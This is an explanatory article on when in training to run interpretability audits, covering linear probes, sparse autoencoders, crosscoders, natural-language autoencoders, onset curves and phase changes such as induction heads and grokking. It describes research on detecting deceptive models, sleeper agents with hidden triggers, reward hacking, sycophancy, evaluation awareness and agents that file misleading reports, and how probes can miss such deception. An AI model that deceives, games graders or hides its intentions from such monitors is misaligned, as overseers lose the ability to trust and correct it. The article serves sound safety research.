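# When in training to run interpretability audits of a model

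## Training stages, checkpoints and what an interpretability audit reads

In an interpretability audit, people examine the numbers a language model computes as it produces text and try to establish what the model represents or intends. Most other tests look at the text itself. Developers train large models over weeks or months, and the internal numbers change throughout, so the result of an audit depends partly on when it is run.

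Suppose a developer saves a copy of a half-trained model on Monday. An auditor tests it with a probe, a small classifier fitted to identify deceptive answers from the model's internal numbers, and finds no sign of deception in a few thousand answers. Training continues, and the developer saves another copy on Friday. Monday's result may still hold for Friday's model. But the model may have learned to deceive in between, or the internal pattern the probe was fitted to may have shifted so that the probe no longer detects it. Monday's result may also have been wrong from the start, because the probe measured something other than deception. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how training proceeds and what a probe measures.

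### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Each of these adjustments is called a training step. The resulting model can continue almost any text but has no settled role as an assistant.

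Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example conversations, and it learns to answer the way the examples do. In preference training, people or another model compare several answers to the same request, and developers adjust the weights to favour the preferred kind. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as a programming problem or a long job with software tools. A grader scores the attempts, and training makes whatever scored well more likely. The boundaries between these stages are loose, since preference training often uses reinforcement learning algorithms and developers repeat and interleave the stages.

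Training stages matter to an auditor because they can introduce different behaviours. Pretraining text includes plenty about deception, but training can reward a deceptive answer over an honest one only once the model's own answers are scored. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that many worrying behaviours arise during fine-tuning, such as sycophancy and reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task.

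A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Each one is a working model that an auditor can load, prompt and inspect. Thousands of training steps may lie between two checkpoints, and auditors cannot later inspect the weights from those steps. Researchers outside the large laboratories depend on the few developers who publish intermediate checkpoints. Barez and colleagues give the Pythia and OLMo model families as examples, which are small compared with current frontier models.

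### Activations and the linear probe

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an introduction for general readers, describes activations as long lists of numbers between a model's input and output words. More precisely, an activation is the vector a model computes at one layer for one position in its input. A large model has dozens of layers, and each vector holds thousands of numbers. Two checkpoints given the same sentence produce different vectors because their weights differ.

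Reading activations is worthwhile because some lies can't be detected from the text. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) compared two specially trained models that both denied having a certain hidden goal, though one of them had it. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, yet a probe on the activations flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. The probe was a small neural network that read many layers and positions at once. The group trained it to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes to be false, so it isn't meant to catch statements that are true but misleading.

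Most probes are simpler. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation x by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = w·x + b

In a two-dimensional example with w = (2, −1) and b = −1, a deceptive answer with the activation (2, 1) scores 2·2 − 1·1 − 1 = 2, and an honest answer with the activation (1, 2) scores 2·1 − 1·2 − 1 = −1. The points that score zero form a straight line, and the probe counts answers on the positive side of it as deceptive. The arithmetic is the same with thousands of dimensions, but the line becomes a flat surface.

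A fitting procedure finds the w and b that best separate the activations of examples labelled honest from those of examples labelled deceptive. A cruder method, which often works, subtracts the average activation of the honest examples from that of the deceptive ones and uses the difference as w.

Researchers usually measure a probe's quality by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues used the subtraction recipe on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave on a hidden cue. Their examples were as simple as a model answering yes or no when asked whether it was doing something dangerous. The resulting probe detected the triggered misbehaviour with an AUC above 0.99.

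AUC is convenient for comparing probes, but it can mislead about how well a probe will work in use. Using a probe requires a threshold, the score above which an answer counts as deceptive. The false-alarm and detection rates at that threshold are the probe's operating point. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out everyday tasks such as returning an online purchase, then compared the agents' reports with records of what had happened. They trained linear probes to find the misleading reports, using activations from a second, open model that reread the transcripts. The probe for outright false claims reached an AUC of 0.979. But with a threshold that raised false alarms on 1% of harmless turns, it caught only 7 of 37 deceptive runs, so a clean result at that setting would be very weak evidence that a run was honest. At 2% it caught 21, and at 5% all 37. The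 agents' runs averaged 16 turns, so if turns were independent, even the 1% setting would flag about one honest run in seven.

### Dictionaries, crosscoders and explanations in words

Researchers must choose in advance the concept a probe looks for, but they can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without choosing one. An SAE is a separate small network that learns to reconstruct each activation h as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary, h ≈ Dz, where D holds the entries and z is mostly zeros. Its training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of z. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each entry, or feature, and name it. However, Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts often share fewer than half their features. A general feature can also fail to activate where a more specific one has taken over.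 For example, a feature for words beginning with S may not activate on "short". When the concept is known in advance, a supervised method such as a probe often detects it better.

A crosscoder extends the SAE to several checkpoints or models. It passes the activations that all of them compute on the same input through one shared list of features, then rebuilds each checkpoint's activations with a separate dictionary. If a feature's entry is close to zero for the earlier checkpoint and large for the later one, training may have added that feature. However, directions can rotate during fine-tuning, and Barez and colleagues warn that present dictionary methods cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one whose direction has changed.

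Natural-language autoencoders describe activations in prose instead of using a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short English description. The other, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from that description alone, and training rewards the pair for a close match. Their autoencoders recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. The team used one on early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another foreign language. Well before the reply began, the descriptions repeatedly described the user's real first language as Russian. This led the team to faulty fine-tuning data in which someone had translated the prompts into English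 but not the responses.

The descriptions also include invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. The team therefore looks for themes that recur across neighbouring positions and puts less weight on single claims. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects to the training goal itself, arguing that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still misdescribe what the activation does. Longer training does not reliably fix these problems. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that every auditing skill tested improved early in the autoencoder's training, but some later got worse. The tool is therefore better for finding possible problems in a model than for ruling them out.

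### What a probe's result is worth

If Monday's probe had found deception, it would have shown that the property is decodable, meaning that a simple rule can recover it from the activations, but not that the model uses the information. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traced the features behind a toxicity probe in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. Deleting features that fed the probe but not the next word cut the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Deleting features that fed only the next word changed that word every time and left the score almost unchanged. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where deleting the first kind of feature changed the next word in a quarter of cases. These tests also checked only the next word, and information that doesn't affect it may still matter a paragraph later.

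Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found that a truth probe on the larger Gemma-2-9B relied only partly on the features that most affected the model's true-or-false answers. Of the 100 features the probe weighted most, 12 were also among the 100 with the most effect on the answer. Removing 16 such shared features flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. This may not matter much for detection, which needs the information to be present but doesn't need the mechanism behind the answer. An auditor who wants to say what the model intends has to intervene on the activations and observe the behaviour.

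A probe's accuracy can also come from the wording of the input. If every deceptive example in the fitting set follows an instruction to lie, a probe can score perfectly by detecting the instruction. One safeguard is a control task, in which researchers assign labels at random and fit the probe again. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels, its accuracy on the real ones shows little about the model.

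Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, push the doubt back from the probe to the network. With enough random nonlinear features, almost any smooth quantity becomes a weighted sum of them, so a sufficiently wide network allows accurate linear probes before it has learned anything. The three tested this on image models, using cartoon scenes in which they knew the position of every person and animal. Probes on a pretrained model recovered 88% of the variance in position. On the same architecture with random weights, probes recovered 33%, and 66% after better tuning. They propose three further tests:

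- predicting the activations from the property instead of the reverse, which explained 18% of the variance in the pretrained model and 2% in the random one;
- checking whether the property lies along the directions in which activations vary most;
- fitting the probe on one drawing style and applying it to another.

The pretrained model beat the random one on all three but still fell well short of a representation organised around position. The paper concludes that probe accuracy is "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence for a linear representation". The percentages should not be applied to language models, but the same baseline is easy to use there because the checkpoint at step zero is an untrained network. If a probe result barely improves on that checkpoint, training contributed little to it.

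A probe can also miss a feature that the model represents. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Probes for black and white pieces reached only 62% to 75% accuracy, which looked like evidence against a linear representation of the board. Probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. Other properties, such as days of the week, lie in a circle, so no single direction captures them. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature definition and dataset. Each new checkpoint is a different model in this sense.

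### Audits, monitoring and the four schedules

In an audit, someone gathers evidence, preferably from more than one of these tools, tests it and judges whether a checkpoint is acceptable. Monitoring is a standing automatic check, such as a probe that scores every answer a model gives and raises a flag above a threshold. The same probe can serve both purposes, but an audit still requires someone to test the evidence and judge the checkpoint, even if monitoring has raised no flags for a week.

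Audits can follow four schedules. A milestone audit happens at a point fixed in advance, such as the end of a training stage, a compute threshold or release. A continuous audit runs automated checks at short, regular intervals throughout training. It is the closest of the four to monitoring, but someone still has to judge the accumulated results. An event-triggered audit starts when a measurement in the run changes, such as when a probe's score jumps. An end-only audit examines only the finished model, so it is a milestone audit with a single milestone. Developers can combine these schedules, for example by running lightweight continuous checks and a full investigation at each milestone.

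What an audit schedule can catch depends on how a representation changes between audits. First, the representation can appear. If the honest and deceptive answers lie mixed in one cloud of points on Monday and have separated into two by Friday, no audit on Monday could have found the difference. Second, it can move. Suppose the two answers from the earlier example trade places, with the deceptive one now at (1, 2) and the honest one at (2, 1). Monday's probe, applied unchanged, gets both wrong, but a new probe fitted on Friday's checkpoint separates them. Real shifts are rarely so neat, but Barez and colleagues confirm that probes and SAEs from one checkpoint perform worse on another. Third, the representation can become unreadable if the two clouds merge or wind around each other until even a new linear probe does no better than guessing. We can't tell from the probe alone whether the information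 is gone or has taken a form that no straight line can divide.

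## How readable representations appear during pretraining

To find out when a representation becomes readable, researchers take a series of checkpoints from one training run and train a separate probe on each, using the same labelled examples. The probes' accuracy usually starts near chance, climbs and then levels off. The onset is the first checkpoint where the probe's accuracy exceeds a chosen threshold.

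As in the image-model tests by Kutluozen and colleagues, the baseline should be an untrained network, not guessing. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) pretrained small models on Wikipedia text and tested whether they had learned to identify who did what to whom. For example, given "The dog took a long walk in the park" and the question "Who took a walk?", the correct answer is "the dog". They froze the transformer layers, trained only the word embeddings and a simple output layer, and scored the overlap between chosen and correct answers. Their largest model scored 44.7. The same architecture scored 26.1 with random layers and 65.8 when everything was fine-tuned. Pretraining therefore accounts for (44.7 − 26.1) / (65.8 − 26.1), or 47%, of fine-tuning's gain over the random network. Without the random network as a baseline, the figure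 would have been 44.7 / 65.8, or 68%.

The probe should also beat a words-only baseline, a classifier that is told which words a text contains but is not given their order or anything from the model.

Early in training, a model's outputs lag behind its activations, so watching only what it writes can miss what it already represents. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Pythia-6.9B prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet" and compared its preference for "are" or "is" with a probe that read from its activations whether the subject was plural. By step 512, less than 1% of the way through training, the probe was almost always right, while the model's choices were still at chance. Probes on the prompt's tokens alone, or on random numbers, stayed near chance. The team traces the lag to the matrix that turns the last activation into word probabilities, which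 the model also has to learn. When they raised that matrix's learning rate in small models, the gap closed sooner.

### Moral content in OLMo-2 1B

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) provides the most detailed onset curves for a value-laden property. The study covers 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, taken every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000, which spans about the first 3% of the text the finished model trained on. Reblitz-Richardson fitted linear probes to all 16 layers at each checkpoint, using pairs of nearly identical sentences, and defined onset as the first checkpoint where accuracy averaged over the layers reached 0.70.

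| Probe | Difference within a pair | Words-only accuracy | Onset step | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral, single word | "betrayed" or "greeted" | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.96 |
| Sentiment | "excellent" or "terrible" | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.98 |
| Moral, compositional | the same lie, told "to protect" or "to humiliate" | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.77 |
| Syntax | correct or scrambled grammar | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.77 |

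Each compositional pair keeps the action fixed and changes a word or two around it. In one pair, a woman lies to her parents either to protect her younger brother or to humiliate him. Reblitz-Richardson wanted a probe to need the context, so he chose contrast words that carry little moral weight alone, though this is debatable for "humiliate".

The onsets in the table follow the words-only column exactly, with the pairs that are easiest to separate by vocabulary coming first. Their order is therefore weak evidence of a curriculum in which the model learns moral words, then moral context, then grammar. At its onset, the single-word probe had an accuracy of 0.76, which is worse than counting words. Reblitz-Richardson therefore treats step 1,000 as the point when moral vocabulary becomes separable and gives the order little weight.

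A transfer test gives better evidence. The compositional pairs come in four constructions, which differ in whether the moral difference lies in the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles of the people involved. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three constructions and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost no contrast words with the others. A words-only classifier scored 0.60 on this test. The probe scored 0.55 on the untrained network, 0.67 at step 2,000 and 0.78 at step 5,000, then levelled off at about 0.82 by step 9,000. It scored 0.85 on the finished model.

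The test shows that the probe isn't memorising particular words, but it doesn't quite show that the model is evaluating actions in context. "Humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" all have unpleasant associations, and a model that has learned these associations could pass without combining the words' meanings. The words-only classifier can't rule this out because it treats every word as unrelated to every other. Sentiment also became readable at step 2,000, about when transfer began to rise. A baseline built from the model's word embeddings alone would help distinguish between the two explanations.

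It is also unclear whether the plateau at 0.77 reflects a limit of the probes or of the model, because the probes average the activations over the whole sentence, which discards much of the information about word order. Reblitz-Richardson proposes repeating the test on larger models to find out.

### Fragility after accuracy levels off

The single-word probe was close to 0.95 by step 4,000 and stayed there for the remaining 32,000 steps. To see whether the representation was still changing, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the test activations and recorded the smallest amount that pushed accuracy below 0.6:

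σ* = min{σ : accuracy on h + ε < 0.6}, where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here h is the activation and σ sets the size of the noise ε. A representation with a low critical noise σ* is fragile. A sentence that the probe scores at 2 needs more noise to cross zero than one it scores at 0.2, so σ* reflects how far apart the two classes are. It also rises when many directions carry the same information.

Averaged over layers, σ* fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, while accuracy stayed flat. The decline disappeared when Reblitz-Richardson rescaled every layer at every checkpoint to the same activation size, with σ* at 13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000. A given amount of noise does more damage to small activations than to large ones, so a lower σ* without rescaling doesn't necessarily mean the representation is more brittle. Rescaling also removed most of the difference between layers,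 because activations in the late layers are about eight times as large as in the early ones.

The corrected metric shows that the representation is about as robust at step 36,000 as at step 4,000, a less striking result than the paper's title suggests. Reblitz-Richardson considers the raw metric safe for comparing checkpoints at a single layer. This seems inconsistent with the correction, because the same 16 layers are averaged at every checkpoint, so rescaling could flatten the curve only if activation sizes changed during training. An auditor comparing checkpoints should use the rescaled metric.

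In a fine-tuning experiment, fragility varied with the training text more than probe accuracy did. Reblitz-Richardson trained the step-1,000 checkpoint further on one of three texts: fables and fairy tales, repetitive statements like "Stealing is wrong", or Darwin. Peak probe accuracy ended at 0.74 or 0.75 in every case, but the rescaled critical noise was 1.37 after the repetitive statements and 1.75 and 1.87 after the two natural texts. The effect is small, and the confidence interval for the difference between the statements and the fables barely excludes zero (0.01 to 0.91).

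### Features that emerge, persist and vanish

A probe curve shows when a property becomes readable, but not what the model builds it from. Naomi Saphra argues in the essay *Interpretability Creationism* that looking only at the finished model can be misleading. A structure in the final checkpoint may be essential to the network, a leftover from an earlier stage of training, like the human tailbone, or a side effect that never did anything, and these can look alike.

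Saphra gives the example of text classifiers that were trained with different random seeds and fell into clusters that generalised differently. Saphra's group examined intermediate checkpoints and found that models central to a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on. This ruled out the possibility that one cluster was just slower runs on their way to joining the other. Saphra proposes repeating any analysis on several checkpoints from the run, but concedes that causal claims need interventions and that some simple claims need no history at all. An auditor needs only the finished model to establish that information is readable in it, though the training history helps with the harder question of what the information is for.

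Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, tried something close to this proposal on subject–verb agreement, the choice between "is" and "are". They studied Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, three open models of about a billion parameters each.

They first chose checkpoints for each model by plotting its accuracy on agreement tests and the similarity of middle-layer activations between every pair of checkpoints, then looking for shifts in either. Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. They therefore took checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion and 4 billion tokens, plus a late one at 286 billion. For OLMo they used 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion and 3 trillion tokens, and for BLOOM 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion and 341 billion.

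Next they trained crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time, with 16,384 shared features and 400 million tokens of text. The reconstructions were good enough to use. Substituting them for the real activations usually raised the model's next-token loss by less than 0.2, but by about 0.35 when the checkpoints were far apart in training.

They then estimated how much each feature helped at each checkpoint. For a given prompt, let m be the log-probability of the wrong verb minus that of the right one. Deleting a useful feature raises m, and the size of the rise is the feature's indirect effect, IE. Bayazit and colleagues approximated it from gradients instead of actually deleting each feature. The relative indirect effect is one checkpoint's share of the total:

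RelIE(c) = |IE(c)| / (|IE(c₁)| + |IE(c₂)| + |IE(c₃)|)

Suppose a feature's effects at three successive checkpoints are 0.02, 0.06 and 0.12. Its shares of the total are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the feature is emerging. Roughly equal shares mean that the model has maintained the feature, and shares concentrated at the start mean that it is vanishing. In Pythia, a feature for the word fragment "-ans" was vanishing, with shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. A feature for prepositions was emerging, with shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. BLOOM maintained a feature for relative pronouns in several languages, with shares of 0.35, 0.32 and 0.32.

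The group read the texts that most activated the ten strongest features at each checkpoint. Early features mostly responded to particular word fragments, and later ones to grammatical classes such as plural nouns for people. In BLOOM, language-specific features gave way to shared ones, though Hindi and Arabic kept more features of their own. Much of this happened after accuracy had levelled off, so a flat accuracy curve doesn't guarantee that a model still does a task the same way. Pythia, for example, answered the agreement questions about equally well at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, but many of its important features mattered at only one of those points.

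The labels need careful interpretation. RelIE ignores the sign of the effect, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another looks maintained. Comparing the chosen checkpoints also misses any feature that appeared and disappeared between them. The names depend on human judgement, and the gradient method doesn't guarantee a causal effect. Barez and colleagues also point out that an apparently new feature may be an old one whose direction has changed. All of this concerns grammar, where every example has a right answer, and nobody has such a clean test for deception.

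### Truth, harm and awareness of being tested

There is little evidence on when properties that matter for safety become readable, and the clearest is for truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) tested 15 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B on short sequences of factual statements in which the earlier statements were either all true or all false. Linear probes fitted to distinguish the two kinds of context had an AUC of 0.47 at step 1,000, 0.65 at step 5,000, 0.75 at step 20,000 and 0.83 at the end of training, step 143,000.

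The paper also offers an explanation for why the truth signal appears late. False claims tend to cluster. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that detects one false claim can therefore predict the next words better by raising the probability of another, but it can detect the first only once it has learned the correct fact. Ravfogel and colleagues saw these stages separately in a one-layer model trained on artificial facts. The model memorised the facts within 1,000 batches, but true and false became linearly separable only after about 7,500. In Pythia the stages overlapped, and the truth signal grew while the model was still learning facts.

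Character traits seem to become readable much earlier. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) prompted 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B to continue passages about a character with some trait, such as evil or sycophancy, and about one with the opposite trait. A second model removed continuations that were incoherent or failed to show the trait. The researchers took the difference between the two average activations as a direction, then added it to the model's activations as it wrote to see whether the trait grew stronger. Adding the direction gives better evidence than a probe score because it changes the model's behaviour.

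Steering with trait directions worked from 0.22% of the way through pretraining. The true onset could be earlier, since the first checkpoints don't produce text coherent enough for the method to run. The effect of the evil direction levelled off by about 12 billion tokens, while the humour direction barely worked by the end of pretraining. Directions from early checkpoints also strengthened the same traits in the post-trained model. A replication on another open model, Apertus-8B, gave broadly similar results but couldn't cover the first 1.4% of training, which came before its earliest public checkpoint. An "evil" direction means that the model can portray a villain, which leaves open whether a model could begin scheming during pretraining.

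*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares 1.7-billion-parameter models given safety material, such as rewritten harmful text and examples of refusals, from the start of pretraining or only after 20% or 60% of it. Linear probes separated safe from unsafe web text better when the material was introduced earlier. The training data therefore affects how readable harmfulness becomes, but the study compared finished models, so it doesn't show when harmfulness first becomes readable.

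A curve showing how well probes detect harmful requests during pretraining would need a word-count baseline. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes clearly beat word counts on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. On an independent set of prompts, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

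*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts with models that already refuse and tracks them through further fine-tuning, so it doesn't show when refusal first appears. Because developers usually teach refusal in post-training, measurements taken during pretraining may reveal little about it.

Research on models' awareness of being tested has mostly compared models of different sizes instead of checkpoints from one training run. Examples are *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) and *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026). The latter covers six Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and three Gemma 2 models. Neither paper shows when in training this awareness appears.

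These probes can also respond to a prompt's format rather than to whether it is a test. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), a standard probe classified more than 94% of deployment prompts as tests when they were formatted like benchmark questions. Training on pairs that separated format from context largely fixed this. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) uses prompt length and random directions as baselines, and any onset curve for this property should include them too.

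### How far the onset date can move

The choice of threshold alone can move the measured onset by tens of thousands of steps. In the truth curve for Pythia-6.9B, the AUC first passes 0.6 at step 5,000 (3% of the way through training), 0.7 at step 20,000 (14%) and 0.8 at step 60,000 (42%). The curve also dips back to 0.78 at step 130,000, so a single reading near the threshold can mislead. He and colleagues used a stricter rule in a related analysis, counting a property as readable only if accuracy beat both a fixed minimum and the untrained model's score by a margin at three checkpoints in a row.

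The measured onset also depends on the random seed. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the compositional moral probe with four seeds and got onsets of 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000 steps. The published figure of 5,000 is where the average curve crosses 0.70. With only 40 test pairs, a few sentences can decide whether a checkpoint reaches 0.70. The seeds changed the probe's starting weights and data split, but the model came from a single training run, so these results can't show how much retraining the model would move the onset.

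When a representation becomes readable also depends on how the probe uses layers and examples. The transfer test on the same moral sentences passed 0.70 at step 3,000, 2,000 steps before the average over all layers did.

There is little evidence on how model size affects when representations become readable. He et al. tested when 35 broad word categories, such as animals, became readable in the matrix that produces word probabilities. The median onset was step 256 in Pythia-160M and step 512 in Pythia-1B, but these are neighbouring checkpoints, and the probes read weights instead of activations. In their study of who did what to whom, Griffiths and Musolesi found that pretraining's gain over a random network grew from 12.1 points in the smallest model to 18.6 in the largest, but they measured this only after pretraining had finished. These results don't support applying an onset from a small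 open model to a frontier one, even as a percentage of training.

### Why each audit needs a positive control

An auditor who applied the truth probe to Pythia-6.9B at step 1,000 would have found no usable difference between true and false contexts (AUC 0.47). This would not have been evidence of honesty, because the model could complete fewer than 1% of the facts correctly and so had almost no knowledge to report honestly or dishonestly. The result also would not have predicted what the probe would find at step 20,000, by which time the difference was readable.

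An auditor can guard against this with a positive control, a set of labelled examples known to contain the property. The auditor runs them through the checkpoint and checks that the probe separates them from labelled negatives better than the untrained network and the words-only classifier do. If the probe fails this check, the auditor should record "not measurable at this checkpoint" rather than "clean". Moskvoretskii and colleagues similarly marked the checkpoints where they could not build a persona direction, instead of scoring them as zero.

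A failed control could mean that the concept isn't there yet, or that the auditor chose the wrong layer or mislabelled the data. A second probe for something that becomes readable early, such as sentiment, helps distinguish these. If the sentiment probe works on the same activations and the deception probe doesn't, a general fault in the probing setup is less likely. The deception examples could still be bad, or the model could represent deception in a form that a linear probe can't read.

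Auditors have to repeat the control at every audit, because passing at one checkpoint doesn't guarantee passing at the next. The control also covers only the kinds of examples the auditor included. A probe might separate honest from dishonest fictional characters long before training has rewarded the model for deceiving anyone. If the model later represents its own deception differently from a character's, the probe will pass the control but miss the model's deception.

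## Sudden changes in training and whether internals give early warning

The truth probe on Pythia-6.9B improved gradually over more than 100,000 training steps, so audits a few thousand steps apart would have tracked the improvement. Other changes happen much faster. A phase change is a change in internals or behaviour that takes few training steps compared with the periods before and after it, so it can start and finish between two audits. If a model's internals reliably changed before its behaviour did, an auditor could monitor them and investigate before the behaviour changed. So far, the evidence that internals give this warning is limited, especially in the kinds of training that matter most for safety.

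### Jumps that come from the metric

Some jumps come from the scoring. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues this about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger, and the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints from one training run. If a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect answer is p¹⁰.

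| Checkpoint | Per-token accuracy | Ten-token exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 90% | 34.9% |
| 6 | 99% | 90.4% |

Per-token accuracy rises by about ten points from each checkpoint to the next. Exact match rises by less than three points over the first three checkpoints, then by more than 55 points between the last two. Someone who saw only the exact-match scores would think the model had suddenly learned the task.

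A pass mark makes a gradual change look more sudden. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, gives the example of a score that grows smoothly with the logarithm of model size. If a benchmark reports only whether the score exceeds a threshold, its result jumps from 0 to 1 at a single model size. Safety evaluations often use a similar threshold, where a grader counts a response as misaligned only if its score falls beyond some cut-off.

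However, changing the metric doesn't remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, using the probability of the correct answer and the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Performance still improved only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. This shows a bend in the curve, but not that the improvement afterwards was fast.

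*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tested models that had learned addition from different random seeds. It replaced exact match with a continuous score, the highest loss on any single token of the answer. The seeds still fell into separate clusters, so thresholding can't be the whole explanation. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, jumped at the same time, which is hard to attribute to any one metric.

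An auditor who sees a jump should therefore plot a continuous score, add checkpoints around the jump, and repeat the test with other prompts. Repeating it with other training seeds would be even better, but nobody will retrain a frontier model for this purpose.

### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known phase change in language models, from a study that followed 34 transformers through training. An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in the text. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. This requires two heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token to the next position, and the second uses that information to find the match.

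The group's example is the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. After induction heads formed, models got better at finishing "The Dursleys", because the name had appeared before. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both previous times.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning, which is how much a model's predictions improve as it reads more of a text, by comparing the loss on the 50th token with the loss on the 500th. The gap was under 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) before the change and about 0.4 after it. Almost all of this growth happened between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, which for large models is 1% to 2% of training. The change left a visible bump in the overall loss curve.

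There is good evidence that induction heads cause at least part of the improvement in in-context learning. One-layer models can't form these heads, and they never gained much in-context learning. When the group changed the architecture so that a single layer could form them, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning.

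None of this is early warning, because the heads formed in the same window as the behaviour. The group had data from only 15 points in training for the large models, too few to show whether the heads or the behaviour came first within that window. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) also found that induction heads in small transformers trained on a synthetic task emerged together with a sudden drop in loss.

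A model can also go through more than one such change. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, models learned in several phases to work out from examples which task they had been given, and each phase had its own circuit. An auditor who has seen one transition shouldn't assume it was the last.

### Grokking and measures built from the finished network

In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but generalises to new ones only much later. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got all of those right, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low until around epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data).

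The researchers then worked out the algorithm the finished network used. It turns each number into an angle on a circle and adds the angles. For a frequency k, the numbers a and b become the angles wₖa and wₖb, where wₖ = 2πk/113. The network's score for a candidate answer c is approximately a weighted sum of terms of the form

cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

which are largest when c is the correct answer. This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Removing any one of them from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it.

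The group built two progress measures from this. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the output. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when those five are removed. A network that has only memorised its examples barely depends on the five frequencies, so its excluded loss stays low, then rises as the network comes to rely on the general algorithm.

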